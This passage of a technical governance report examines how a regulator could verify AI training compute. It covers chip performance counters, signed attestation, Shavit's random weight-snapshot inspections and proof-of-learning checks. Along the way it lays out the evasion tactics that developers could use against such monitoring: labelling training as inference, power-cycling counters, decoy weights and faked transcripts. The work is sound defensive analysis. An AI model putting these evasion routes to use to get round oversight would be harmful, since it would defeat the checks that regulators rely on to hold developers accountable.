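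The same records are much less helpful inside a declared site. In NVIDIA's 100-megawatt design with 40,000 Rubin chips, 1,800 chips use about 4.5 megawatts, which ordinary variation in power use could easily hide. Energy use is also a poor measure of computation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, explain that the energy per operation depends on the number format, the chip's voltage and even the values it multiplies. A developer could run its declared work with as little energy as possible and use the energy saved for something else. In the worst case they found for NVIDIA's A100, power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to the most the chip could have done in its declared format. The limit on possible hidden work became much tighter when the inspector could re-run the declared work and restrict how the developer operated the chips.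 A domestic regulator could demand both by law.

Inspectors can confirm the register by visiting sites. A site with 40,000 Rubin chips has about 556 racks, which a small team could count in a day, and cameras could then show whether any racks left the building. Shavit's proposal would reduce the work further by checking only a random sample of chips. These visits would make it very risky for a lawful company to build a secret data centre, but they would not reveal a secret job run on registered chips.

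### What remains for the chip to prove

If a developer rents all its chips from independent providers, the regulator needs little from the chips. Invoices give a start date and an upper limit on the compute used, and the regulator can add up totals from several providers. Hardware would help mainly when a run is close to the threshold and the customer controls the only utilisation readings.

A developer with its own data centres could still run an undeclared job on declared chips and then alter the logs. To detect this, the regulator needs utilisation figures the developer cannot change, and evidence of which chips worked together and when. O'Gara and colleagues think future hardware could support verifiable reports of both, possibly with encrypted connections between chips to confirm which ones formed a cluster.

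## Operation counters and signed reports on Nvidia's data-centre chips

NVIDIA's data-centre chips already measure their own utilisation and can sign reports about their identity and software. If they also signed a count of their operations, a regulator would have a utilisation figure the developer could not easily alter. But NVIDIA built the two features for different purposes, and they conflict on the H100. Even an accurate signed count would not show what the operations were for.

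### What the chips already count

The H100's performance counters track floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power consumption and data traffic, according to a 2024 RAND report by Kulp and colleagues, cited by Ansari. The traffic counters cover NVLink, which connects chips to one another, and PCIe, which connects them to the rest of the server.

Most training arithmetic takes place in tensor cores, circuits that multiply blocks of numbers. For these, *Field Identifiers*, a reference for NVIDIA's monitoring software, lists running counts of busy clock cycles, not of operations, and warns that some chips may not support every reading. NVIDIA's Grace, a general-purpose processor, does have counters for floating-point operations, according to NVIDIA's *Measuring Workload Performance with Hardware Performance Counters*.

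The regulator needs to know the number format to convert busy cycles into operations. An H100 has 132 groups of cores, each able to perform 4,096 operations per cycle in BF16 or 8,192 in FP8. The tensor-core counters separate double-precision, half-precision and integer work, but none is specific to FP8. The same reading could therefore represent 10^26 operations in BF16 or 2 × 10^26 in FP8.

Estimating a chip's operations from the percentage of time its tensor cores are active can also be inaccurate. In an example from NVIDIA's *Feature Overview*, an A100, the H100's predecessor, performed about 253 trillion operations per second while its tensor cores were active 93% of the time. Multiplying that percentage by the A100's rated peak of 312 trillion gives 290 trillion, about 15% too high. The chip was probably running below its top clock speed, in which case a count of cycles would have given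 a more accurate estimate than a percentage of the peak.

The same guide, which covers an older version of the software, gives a default rate of one reading per second. Some chips cannot measure everything at once, so the software alternates between groups of readings. The operator can pause collection with a single command, which leaves gaps in the record. NVIDIA recommends pausing when engineers use its other profiling tools, so a gap doesn't prove that anyone cheated. Some readings may also be missing while a chip is working, according to NVIDIA's *DCGM Release Notes*, and the energy total restarts whenever the operator reloads the driver, the software that controls the chip.

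Still, collecting these readings is routine. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) uses four weeks of readings, taken once a minute, from 208 H100s in a working university cluster. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Profiling Metrics*, the company's scheduling software already adds up counter readings by chip, job and machine. A developer would need little new software to report a total, but the regulator would have to trust the developer not to change that total.

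### What the attestation signs

Attestation on the H100 is part of confidential computing, a mode that protects a customer's data from the cloud company that owns the chip. *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, describes how the customer checks the chip before sending any data. The customer generates a nonce, a random number used once, and requests a report. A processor inside the chip signs a set of "measurements", digital fingerprints of the chip's software. The customer then checks the chip's certificate and signature, and compares the fingerprints with those of approved versions.

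NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* describes several results, including whether the certificate is still valid and whether it matches the chip's firmware. None of them concerns how much work the chip has done.

NVIDIA says the H100 disables all its performance counters when confidential computing is fully on, because an attacker could use them to infer secrets. Researchers have used such counters to recover secret data from protected virtual machines on AMD processors. NVIDIA also provides a developer mode for profiling, but warns in its release notes that chips in that mode fail attestation. Turning confidential computing off makes the counters available but removes the protections. The H100 therefore appears to have no mode in which it can both count its work and pass this attestation.

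Nvidia could probably resolve the conflict in a future chip, because attackers need frequent, detailed readings, whereas a regulator needs perhaps one total a day. The chip could keep its counters running, let only its signing processor read them, and release a total at fixed intervals. The H100's hardware enforces the block on counters, so a firmware update may not be enough.

### Attesting chips that work together

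Attestation at first covered single chips and now covers larger groups. NVIDIA's first general release supported one H100 at a time. A later mode, Protected PCIe, covers a server's GPUs and the four switches that connect them. NVIDIA supports no other arrangement in that mode and no profiling tools. Google Cloud's software accepts reports from single chips, Protected PCIe and a third, multi-chip mode. Intel's service can check several GPUs in a batch, together with the processor that controls them.

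Network equipment can now sign reports as well. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers the NVLink 6 switch and several network adapters. NVIDIA explains that the verifier can supply its own nonce for trays of switches.

A regulator could therefore check every device in a data centre, one machine at a time. But a run on 32,000 H100s occupies 4,000 eight-chip machines, and 4,000 valid reports would not show that those machines were training the same model or reveal another 1,000 machines that the developer had left out.

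O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypted connections, which would help here because only chips with the right key could take part in a job. A protected log of which chips received the key would then list the participants. The H100 has encryption circuits for PCIe, but O'Gara and colleagues expected NVLink to need its own.

### From a debugging counter to legal evidence

The law first has to define what the counter counts. A tensor-core instruction that multiplies an m × k block of numbers by a k × n block performs 2 × m × n × k operations, counting multiplications and additions separately. For a 64 × 16 block and a 16 × 256 block, that is 524,288. If the counter added each instruction's number of operations to its total, the regulator would no longer have to guess the number format. A separate total for each format would still be useful, because an auditor could compare it with the developer's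 training settings. The counter would also have to include integer operations under the American state laws. Legislators would have to decide whether to count the multiplications by zero that a chip skips.

If the chip saved its total only once an hour, a developer could cut the power every 59 minutes and the saved total would never rise. The capacitor that O'Gara and colleagues propose would prevent this. A second counter for restarts would make the attempt visible, since 90 days of roughly hourly power cuts would add about 2,200 restarts.

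Each chip would sign its total with its built-in key. The connection between the counter and the key is easier to attack than the key itself. If the driver reads the counter and passes the figure to the signing processor, the signature proves only that the driver supplied that figure, so the signing processor has to read the counter directly.

A valid signature also does not show when the chip made the report, so a developer could send an old report with a lower total. To prevent this, the regulator would send each chip a nonce (a number used only once), which the chip would include in the signed message. NVIDIA's attestation already works this way.

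The nonce also limits when a report could have been signed. If the regulator sends it at 9:00 and receives the report at 9:05, the chip must have signed within those five minutes, whatever its own clock shows. With one challenge a day, the regulator could therefore see how much work each chip did that day. At an assumed one kilobyte per report, 100,000 chips would produce only 100 megabytes a day. Where developers keep their clusters off the internet for security, staff could carry the challenges in and the reports out, although the timing would be less exact. To establish the hour a licensed run started, the regulator would need more frequent challenges or a protected clock.

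The regulator would then subtract each chip's first reading from its last and add up the differences. Each chip counts only its own arithmetic, so the sum is correct even if thousands of chips share a job. Errors can arise when software reports the same work in more than one way. For example, an operator can divide an Nvidia chip into as many as seven parts, and the software can report on both the whole chip and each part. Adding all these figures would count the same operations twice.

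Assigning the total to particular models is harder. Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10^25 FLOP on a model, copies it to two clusters, trains each copy for another 10^25 FLOP, and merges the results. The merged model took 8 × 10^25 FLOP, but a regulator that added up the full history of each copy would get 1.4 × 10^26 and wrongly conclude that the model was above the threshold. The regulator needs a list of the separate contributions so that it counts the shared 6 × 10^25 only once. Ansari reports that flexHEG, a proposed design with a sealed processor beside each chip, includes tracking that avoids this double counting.

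Some chips will fail before they can give a final reading. With daily readings, each failure would leave at most one day of work unrecorded, or about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP at 40% utilisation, which is negligible. An inspector could ask to see the chips reported as dead, in case the developer was still using them.

### Reconciling the count with the declaration

Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s that average 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second over 90 days:

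100,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (7.78 × 10^6 seconds) = 3.11 × 10^26 FLOP

The developer declares 1.0 × 10^26 operations for a single training run, 1.5 × 10^26 for inference and 0.5 × 10^26 for experiments. These add up to 3.0 × 10^26, which leaves about 1.1 × 10^25 of the counted operations unexplained.

| Part of the total | FLOP | Room for a hidden run of 10^26? | Room for a hidden run of 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
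| Declared as inference | 1.5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Declared as experiments | 0.5 × 10^26 | No | Yes |
| Unexplained | 0.11 × 10^26 | No | Yes, barely |

The unexplained part is not a serious concern for the American states' threshold of 10^26. Even if the same amount went unexplained every quarter and the developer used all of it to train one model, the total after a year would be 4.4 × 10^25.

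The EU's threshold of 10^25 is much more demanding. The unexplained part is large enough for a reportable run, but it is only 3.5% of the fleet's total, so a counter that read 3.5% too high would produce the same gap. Rounding could produce nearly as large a gap. If the developer rounded its figures to two significant digits, the training and inference totals could each be 5 × 10^24 too low. The European Commission's 30% margin would permit an error of 3 × 10^25 on the training run alone. A regulator would need tighter reporting rules before it could treat this gap as evidence.

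Labelling training as inference could hide a larger training run than the gap could. If the developer had secretly completed a second training run of 10^26 FLOP and performed only 5 × 10^25 FLOP of inference, it could declare all 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP as inference. The declared figures would still add up to 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP, the gap would still be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and every chip's signature would be valid.

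### What could support the inference label

The best evidence is probably outside the chip. At roughly two operations per parameter per token, 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP of inference on a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token corresponds to:

(1.5 × 10^26) ÷ (2 × 10^11) = 7.5 × 10^14 tokens, or about 8 trillion a day

The regulator could compare this figure with customer bills and server logs. If these showed only 2.5 × 10^14 tokens, those tokens would account for 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer would have to explain the other 10^26. The comparison would be approximate, because free users do not appear on bills and long documents take more operations per token. The developer could also invent users, but false accounts would involve more employees and leave more evidence for auditors to find.

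Some inference is part of training. In reinforcement learning, a common method of refining models, a model generates many answers and the training software adjusts it to make answers like the best ones more likely. A chip performs the same kind of arithmetic to generate these answers as it does to generate answers for customers. The law should therefore count generating answers as inference when they go to users and as training when the developer feeds them back into a model.

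Other readings from the chip can help to some extent in distinguishing inference from training. When a model writes text, the chip fetches each active weight from memory and performs two operations on it for each user being served at once. A BF16 weight takes two bytes, so the number of operations per byte equals the number of users. An H100 can perform about 300 BF16 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, so with fewer than about 300 users, its tensor cores spend some of their time waiting for memory. They wait less in training, which reuses each weight for many tokens at a time. High memory activity with low tensor-core activity therefore supports a claim of inference. But a chip reading a long prompt behaves more like one in training, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that a developer could add pointless activity to confuse a classifier.

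A more robust option is to limit what the inference chips can do. O'Gara and colleagues describe a "fixed set", an idea from Kulp and colleagues, in which a pod of chips has fast internal connections but only slow connections to anything else. The developer in the example could put about 48,000 chips, enough for its declared inference, in such pods. Each pod could still serve users, but the pods would struggle to train a large model together. An inspector could check the wiring, and the chips' root of trust could help detect unauthorised changes.

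This would be expensive for the developer, which could no longer use the same chips to serve users during the day and train at night. It would also need a secure way to replace broken chips. The limit becomes less effective as researchers find ways to train over slower connections.

A cheaper safeguard is to make the developer label each job when it starts and send the regulator the list every day. The developer could not then move a finished run into whichever category had room at the end of the quarter. It could still give a job a false label at the start, but the engineers working on that job would see the label, and any of them could report it.

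### Counting compared with powered-on time

A regulator could do without counters and use the ceiling it calculates for cloud customers, which is powered-on time multiplied by peak speed. For 100,000 H100s over 90 days, that is 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP in BF16 and 1.5 × 10^27 in FP8. The FP8 ceiling is five times the declared 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP that the chips actually performed. The difference of 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP would remain unaccounted for, enough for 12 hidden runs at the American threshold.

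But powered-on time is much easier to measure. The regulator can take it from invoices or a simple timer, and nobody has to decide what counts as an operation. How much a counter adds depends on the size of the fleet:

| H100s in use for 90 days | Powered-on time × peak speed | Operation counter, at 40% utilisation in BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 6,400 | Rules out a run of 10^26 | Not needed |
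| 6,400 to 32,000 | Cannot rule it out | Rules it out |
| More than 32,000 | Cannot rule it out | Cannot rule it out without reliable labels |

Counters are most useful for the middle group, because the whole fleet's total is below 10^26, so the regulator can ignore the labels. These figures cover only one quarter, so the regulator would have to keep adding up the counts in case a run continued into the next.

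Operation counters will probably become more valuable with newer chips. An H100's peak speed in FP8 is five times its speed in BF16 at 40% utilisation, and the equivalent ratio for Rubin, whose peak is in NVFP4, is about 22. If a regulator knew only how long the chips were powered on, a developer that trained in BF16 on Rubin chips would look far more suspicious than it should.

### Cost, overhead and readiness

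Counting operations should add little overhead, because NVIDIA already builds performance counters into its chips. Confidential computing can add more. Tinfoil (2026) measured training on Blackwell, the NVIDIA generation between the H100's and Rubin, and reports throughput losses of 18% to 32%, which would extend a 90-day training run to between 110 and 132 days. Other tests found much smaller effects. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* found that computation inside H100-generation chips was unaffected and that the delays came from transfers between the GPU and the server's main processor. NVIDIA found minimal overhead on its Blackwell Ultra chips. Both studies tested inference, so Tinfoil's figures are more relevant to a training run.

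Signed counting should not require the full confidential mode, however. The regulator needs to know that the total is genuine, but it doesn't need the chip to encrypt the developer's data. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a protected meter and a small security module for the keys might be enough.

Purpose-built counters are some way off. Ansari says on-chip metering still needs research and development, and cites Barnett and colleagues, who noted that there were no working prototypes. Aarne and colleagues estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the technology, and that it would need another four years to spread widely enough.

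A firmware version might be ready sooner. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes an update that would disable chips without a current licence, and estimates that existing chips could support it within a year if they have certain security features. Signed counter readings would probably need similar features. The same count could later be deducted from a licensed allowance, but a reporting law would not require that.

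Counters would be much less useful to the regulator while developers still had many chips without them. If 20,000 of the 100,000 H100s had no counter, the regulator would have to estimate their operations from their FP8 peak, which gives up to 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP for those chips alone, as much as the whole fleet actually performed. O'Gara and colleagues assume that AI chips last about three years, so this problem should shrink fairly quickly once new chips include counters. Until then, the developer could run its older chips in small, separate clusters, where a large training run would be impractical.

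### What the readings would reveal

Detailed readings could expose trade secrets. A competitor might work out part of a model's design from its number formats and memory traffic patterns, and a sudden rise in activity could reveal that a new model was coming. O'Gara and colleagues worry that leaks, or even the fear of them, could push developers to race one another.

The regulator can work with much less detail, since a daily total for each chip, broken down by number format, is enough for the calculation above. The developer could keep those totals on its own premises, where an approved program would check the signatures, add up the totals and send only the result. The regulator would still want a right to see each chip's figures when the result didn't match the declaration.

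O'Gara and colleagues recommend that owners always know what their chips disclose. Signed reports can work this way, because the developer's staff can pass the regulator's challenge to the chip and read the report before sending it. O'Gara and colleagues contrast this approach with the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with built-in government access to voice messages. It was never widely used, partly because of objections about privacy and security weaknesses.

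Military work is harder to handle. A government may not want a civilian regulator to see how much computing a classified project uses, but an exemption would give developers another way to hide a run. A separate, security-cleared inspector could check the chips used for classified work and confirm the total.

### Relying on the chip maker's firmware

Under NVIDIA's current system, the regulator would have to trust NVIDIA at almost every step. NVIDIA writes the firmware and supplies the reference fingerprints for approved software. It often performs the check too, since Intel's service sends the GPU part of the evidence to NVIDIA. NVIDIA would gain little from a deliberate undercount and lose a lot if it were discovered, so an honest mistake is more likely. If the firmware mishandled one number format, every chip of that type would make the same error and sign the wrong total.

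Ansari considers adapted performance counters the cheapest option but the weakest against determined attackers, because firmware can access them and NVIDIA designed them for debugging. He recommends them for near-term domestic regulation, where providers cooperate, and prefers a sealed separate processor where the regulator needs greater assurance. Relying on the counters seems reasonable for a developer that buys its chips from NVIDIA, since it cannot sign new firmware and would risk heavy penalties if it exploited a flaw.

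An operation counter is less convincing when the developer designs its own chips. Google would sign the firmware that counts operations on its own TPUs, and other developers with chip-design projects could end up in the same position. A counter from such a developer would be only slightly more convincing than its ordinary logs.

The regulator could reduce its dependence on the maker by reviewing the firmware's source code and adding its own signature to approved versions. Chips would then refuse any version without both signatures. Ansari also mentions OpenTitan and Caliptra, open-source root-of-trust designs that outside experts can examine. The regulator should run its own verification service instead of relying on the maker's.

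Inspectors could test the counters by running a calculation with a known number of operations on a few hundred randomly chosen chips and comparing that number with the signed count. NVIDIA's monitoring software already includes a tool that generates a known workload for checking readings. A dishonest chipmaker could write firmware that recognised a standard test, so inspectors should sometimes use a short stretch of the developer's own training instead and calculate the number of operations from the model's design.

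## Shavit's 2023 proposal: random snapshots and chip inspections

An operation counter cannot show what a chip's operations were for, so a developer could pass off a training run as inference. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit proposes that each chip also save a fingerprint of the model's weights at random moments. The developer would keep a full record of every training run, and inspectors would examine a sample of chips to check that each fingerprint came from a recorded run. A fingerprint that matched none of the records would be evidence of a hidden run.

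### What the chip saves

Large models do not fit in one chip's memory, so training software splits the weights into shards and gives one to each chip. Each chip updates its shard after every batch, so the shard depends on all the data and settings used up to that point. A shard contains millions or billions of values, and two different runs are extremely unlikely to produce the same ones.

At a random moment, the firmware would freeze the chip, copy its shard to the developer's storage and compute a hash, a short code that changes if any number in the shard changes. The moment would be random because a developer that knew it in advance could swap in the weights of a harmless model. The firmware would store the hash on the chip, in memory that no other software can write to, or sign it and send it to a server that the regulator trusts. An inspector could later ask for the shard itself, and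 the developer could not substitute a different one because its hash would not match the recorded one.

An inspector cannot tell from a hash alone which model it came from. The developer therefore keeps a training transcript for each run, containing the training data in order, the settings, and checkpoints (copies of all the weights, saved at intervals). Small runs need transcripts too, because an inspector with a single shard cannot tell how large the run was.

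### What the inspectors do

The regulator picks chips at random from a register of all the chips the developer owns. Inspectors can go to the data centre, or the developer can remove the server's storage drives and send the server to a neutral site. The inspectors check that the chip's serial number matches the one they asked for, which also confirms that the developer has not secretly sold the chip. They copy the hashes from its log and look for signs of tampering. Afterwards they match the hashes to transcripts and re-run parts of the transcripts to check that they are genuine.

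Shavit thinks remote, signed reports might be enough to deter most developers. Inspections are meant to catch a developer that has broken the chips' security, which an owner with unlimited physical access could eventually do. Most such attacks damage the chip in ways an inspector can find, and finding one damaged chip is enough to expose a large run.

### How many chips to inspect

Shavit's Equation 1 gives the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period:

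s ≥ [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − (H ÷ (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm)))] × (Tm ÷ T)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| s | Chips to inspect in each monitoring period | To be calculated |
| p | Desired probability of catching the run | 0.9 |
| H | Compute threshold, in FLOP | 10^26 |
| a | FLOP that one chip can perform in a day | 8.64 × 10^19 (H100, BF16) |
| T | Length of the run, in days | 30 |
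| C | Chips the developer owns | 100,000 |
| f | Average number of snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| Tm | Length of the monitoring period, in days | 30 |
| e | Mathematical constant | About 2.718 |

The equation starts with the number of chips the run needs:

H ÷ (a × T) = 10^26 ÷ (8.64 × 10^19 × 30) = 38,580 chips

That is 38.6% of the fleet, so a randomly chosen chip has a 38.6% chance of having taken part. It also needs to have saved a snapshot. At 0.1 a day, a chip averages three snapshots in 30 days, and the chance that it saved at least one is 1 − e^(−3), or 95%. One inspection therefore catches the run with a probability of 0.386 × 0.95, or 36.7%. The logarithms give the number of inspections needed to bring this up to 90%:

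s = log(0.1) ÷ log(1 − 0.367) = 5.04

Inspectors would need to check about five chips a month. Five would give them an 89.8% chance and six 93.5%. The last factor in the equation, Tm ÷ T, equals 1 here. For a run that lasts several monitoring periods, it reduces the number of inspections needed in each period, because inspectors get several chances.

If the developer owned a million chips, the same run would occupy only 3.9% of them, and inspectors would have to check about 62 a month. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, so this would still be less than a full-time job.

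For a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips, Shavit's table of examples lists 60 inspections a year, whereas the equation gives about 45. The table appears to use a linear approximation, replacing log(1 − x) with −x. The approximation makes little difference when the run uses a small share of the fleet, but overstates the number of inspections when the run uses about half.

### What the equation assumes

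The equation assumes that every chip works at its full rated speed, which minimises the number of chips the run needs. At 40% utilisation, the developer would need 96,450 chips to finish in 30 days, and inspecting a single chip would have a 92% chance of catching the run. In FP8, however, the run would need half as many chips, and inspectors would have to check 12 a month. With 100,000 Rubin chips at full speed in NVFP4, the run would need only about 1,100 of them, and inspectors would have to check 219 a month.

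The 90% also applies only to runs of at least twice the threshold. A snapshot taken before a run reaches 10^26 FLOP doesn't prove a violation, since the developer could have stopped there, and a run that barely passes the threshold leaves few snapshots afterwards. Shavit therefore counts only snapshots from the 10^26 FLOP of training after the threshold, so the example describes a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP whose second half takes 30 days. To cover runs of 10^26 FLOP, the regulator could set H to 5 × 10^25 FLOP and inspect 12 chips a month instead of five. Some of the snapshots it caught would have been taken before the run reached the legal threshold, but they would still give the regulator good reason to demand the rest of the records.

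A developer would gain little by using fewer chips for longer, because inspectors would have more chances to find them. Shavit calculates that the tactic lowers the probability of detection by less than 5% for runs that use up to a fifth of the fleet. The run in the example uses a larger share. Stretching it over a year would reduce the probability from 90% to about 85%, and few developers would accept an 11-month delay for that. Spreading the run over more chips for less time would make detection more likely, since the same number of snapshots would end up on more chips.

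Several companies could each contribute a few chips to a shared run, so that the run used only a small share of any one company's chips. A national regulator could respond by sampling from all the companies' chips as a single fleet.

Snapshots may be a bigger burden on the developer than inspections are on the regulator. In a synchronised run, all the chips may have to wait while one saves its shard. With 38,580 chips each taking 0.1 snapshots a day, this would happen about every 22 seconds. If each pause lasted a second, the run would lose between 4% and 5% of its time. It seems better for each chip to take a snapshot only once every 100 days, which would cut the loss to under 0.5%. The regulator could compensate by inspecting 22 chips a month instead of five.

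### Checking that a transcript is genuine

A developer could invent a transcript to explain a snapshot, so inspectors have to test whether the run it describes would have produced that shard. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, and even with an honest transcript, the repeat would probably not produce exactly the same weights.

This is because chips round the result of almost every floating-point operation. Suppose a chip kept only three significant digits and had to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Starting with 100 + 0.4, it would round to 100, and adding the other 0.4 would again give 100. Starting with 0.4 + 0.4, it would get 0.8, and then 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits but divide long sums among thousands of circuits, and different chips group the numbers differently. As *Hawkeye* (2026) points out, the order can vary even on the same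 hardware, so a correct calculation may not match when an auditor repeats it. In training, each step starts from the result of the last, so the small differences accumulate.

Proof-of-learning avoids both problems by repeating short segments and allowing a margin of error. Jia and colleagues introduced it in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) as a way for developers to prove that they had trained a model themselves. The inspector chooses a checkpoint, trains from there with the data and settings in the transcript, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The segment passes if:

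distance between the two sets of weights ≤ ε

Here ε is a tolerance large enough to allow for rounding. If the developer had invented a tenth of the segments, checking 29 at random would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one. However, a developer trying to understate its compute could omit thousands of steps between two checkpoints, and a random check would probably miss that gap. The weights would usually have moved much farther across it than across other gaps. Shavit suggests that developers may have to disclose the distances between checkpoints, so that inspectors can choose which segments to re-run.

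*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites two later studies in which researchers faked proofs-of-learning with little computation. Shavit's proposal also needs a stronger guarantee than the original method offers. Proof-of-learning only has to stop an impostor who would use less computation than the original training took, but a developer hiding a run already has the true transcript and might use more computation than the run took to fake another. Shavit calls this stricter task proof-of-training-transcript and leaves it as an open problem.

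Several rules would make a fake transcript harder to produce. Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that an inspector can regenerate from a short code, so that a developer could not report one long run as several short ones. Fine-tuning starts from an existing model, so the law would have to treat it as a continuation of that model's transcript. The rules could also require the developer to log a hash of its settings and data order before training begins, when it cannot yet know which weights the chips will save. This would not work for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of the data as it trains. Inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do.

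### Progress by 2026

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud worked on part of the problem in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). Their method relies on the fact that a model temporarily remembers recent training examples especially well, so a checkpoint contains evidence of the data used just before it was saved. But *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reports that the method could not reliably detect data that the developer had added without declaring it.

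Liu and Sharma's own system makes a signed record of every training step and replays about 1% of the steps at random while training continues. If a developer falsified 500 steps, a 1% sample would have about a 0.7% chance of missing them all. The system added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use, but the largest model tested had only two billion parameters and was trained on two chips. The system also relies on the developer being unable to alter a concealed program that runs on the developer's machine. A regulator could trust that program more if the chip's root of trust protected it.

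Other researchers have made exact replay possible. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 1.6 billion parameters that the company Gensyn trained on 400 billion tokens with 48 H100s. The software fixes the order of every sum, so anyone can repeat any step on an ordinary computer and get identical weights. Training took about five times as long as with standard software; at that rate, a 90-day run would take about 15 months. By the usual formula, Gensyn's run used 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP, about 26,000 times less than the American threshold.

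Most of that slowdown may be unnecessary if the inspector uses the same type of chip as the developer. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports that making training exactly repeatable on eight H100s increased training time by 1.6% to 8.2%. Large runs may slow down more, because repeatable settings reduced communication speed by 64% to 89% with one common way of dividing a model among chips.

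Their main proposal is to use zero-knowledge proofs instead of having the inspector re-run calculations. These cryptographic proofs verify a claim about data without revealing the data. They cite an earlier estimate that such proofs would add about 500,000 times the cost of training. Their design checks randomly chosen pieces of the calculation, and they estimate an overhead of 2% to 10%. They expect a proof of concept to take about 36 months. The design does not yet cover mixtures of experts, reinforcement learning or runs across several data centres, so it would leave out many current frontier models.

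The snapshots may be closer to use than the replay methods. In 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated the feasibility of on-chip weight logging as medium and estimated that it would take one to five years. It also described logging as worth trying even on existing chips.

### Finding the weights, and chips that do other work

The firmware has to locate the weights in memory, and different training programs store them in different places. If the developer could freely choose which location the firmware reads, it could keep a harmless model's weights there as a decoy while training another model elsewhere. Shavit suggests logging a copy of the program along with the weights, so that inspectors can later work out where the program stored them. A stricter option is to let chips run only programs that a trusted server has checked and signed. But developers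 change their training code constantly, and waiting for approval each time could slow them down a lot.

Inspectors could record what chips send to each other instead of searching the chips' memory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes devices on the network cables that log random samples of this traffic for inspectors to compare with the declared work. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes recording cryptographic commitments to encrypted network traffic and asking the developer to explain randomly chosen outputs. These devices do not require new chips, but they cannot record traffic that stays inside a single machine.

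AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, which has no model weights to save. Shavit knows of no straightforward way for firmware to recognise such jobs, and concludes that some chips would have to be exempt for now. The guarantee would then cover only the remaining chips. If a developer could exempt 20,000 of its 100,000 H100s, those chips could complete a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP in about 145 days at 40% utilisation. The regulator could reduce this risk by limiting exempt chips to slow connections with one another.

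Inference is easier to verify, because a chip serving a finished model keeps the same weights from day to day. Its snapshots should match a model that the developer has on file, so nobody has to re-run anything. If a developer labelled a training run as inference, the hashes would keep changing, so snapshots could expose a false label that an operation counter would miss, as long as the firmware sampled the right part of memory.

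### What a domestic regulator could leave out

Shavit designed the system to work between rival governments as well as within one country, and some of its most difficult parts are meant for the international case. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a scheme between states that would need special-purpose hardware in data centres and another data centre that both sides had verified. Shavit similarly proposes a "trusted cluster", cut off from outside networks, where the developer can re-run segments of a training run without showing its data to the inspectors.

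A domestic regulator could instead order the developer to re-run the segments on its own chips while inspectors watched. The inspectors would choose the segments and the machines, and could face legal penalties for leaking secrets. The re-run would use the same chips and software as the original, which would avoid many of the differences that make exact replay fail. Repeating 1% of a 10^26 FLOP run would still occupy 1,000 H100s for about a month at 40% utilisation, although a few short segments would usually be enough to check a compute total.

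The regulator could probably also accept transcripts that a determined state could fake. A compliance-minded developer would have to pay to produce a fake, involve engineers in making it, and risk a much more serious charge than late reporting. Ordinary proof-of-learning, combined with interviews and invoices, may therefore be adequate for domestic regulation even though it is too weak for a treaty.

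Shavit notes that governments often require companies to keep records, and that refusing to cooperate would suggest guilt, as in a financial audit. A legislature could go further and make it an offence to refuse an inspection or fail to produce a transcript for a logged snapshot. The regulator would then not have to prove how large the missing run was. This would also remove most of the difficulty with runs between one and two times the threshold, since even an early snapshot without a transcript would be a violation.

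But a regulator can use its power to order records only if it knows which records to ask for. A developer that denies a run took place will not hand over the run's transcript, so the regulator needs the snapshots, or other evidence that the developer cannot edit, to show that the run existed. Inspectors could instead try arriving unannounced and copying the memory of a few chips. If the 38,580-chip run was under way, checking five chips would detect it with a probability of 91%. But a run on newer chips could finish in a few days, and the inspectors would probably arrive too late.

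With snapshots and heavy penalties, the regulator would need to inspect very few chips. In the earlier example, where a developer would gain $300 million by hiding a run, a $1.8 billion penalty required the hardware to catch only about 2.5% of violations. Inspecting one chip after the run would catch 36.7% of violations in the fleet of 100,000 H100s and 3.7% in a fleet of a million. With a $500 million penalty, the hardware had to catch 53%, which would require inspecting two chips in the smaller fleet. These figures assume that the firmware works and that every unexplained snapshot leads to the full penalty.

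### When a compute total is enough

Whether a regulator needs any of this depends on what the law asks.

| Question | Is a compute total enough? | What else the regulator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Did the whole fleet stay below 10^26 FLOP? | Yes | A full list of chips |
| Did any one model exceed 10^26 FLOP? | Only if the whole fleet stayed below | Evidence of which jobs produced which model |
| Did rejected synthetic data come from a failed experiment? | No | Job records from the time |
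| Did the developer train mainly on biological sequences? | No | A random sample of the training data |
| Is the model more capable than its licence allows? | No | The finished weights, for testing |

For a reporting law with a threshold of 10^26 operations, transcripts and snapshots become useful once the developer's fleet is large enough to have done a reportable run alongside its other work. A transcript also contains the model's size and the number of training tokens, so an official could use it to calculate the run's total compute by the EU's architecture-based method.

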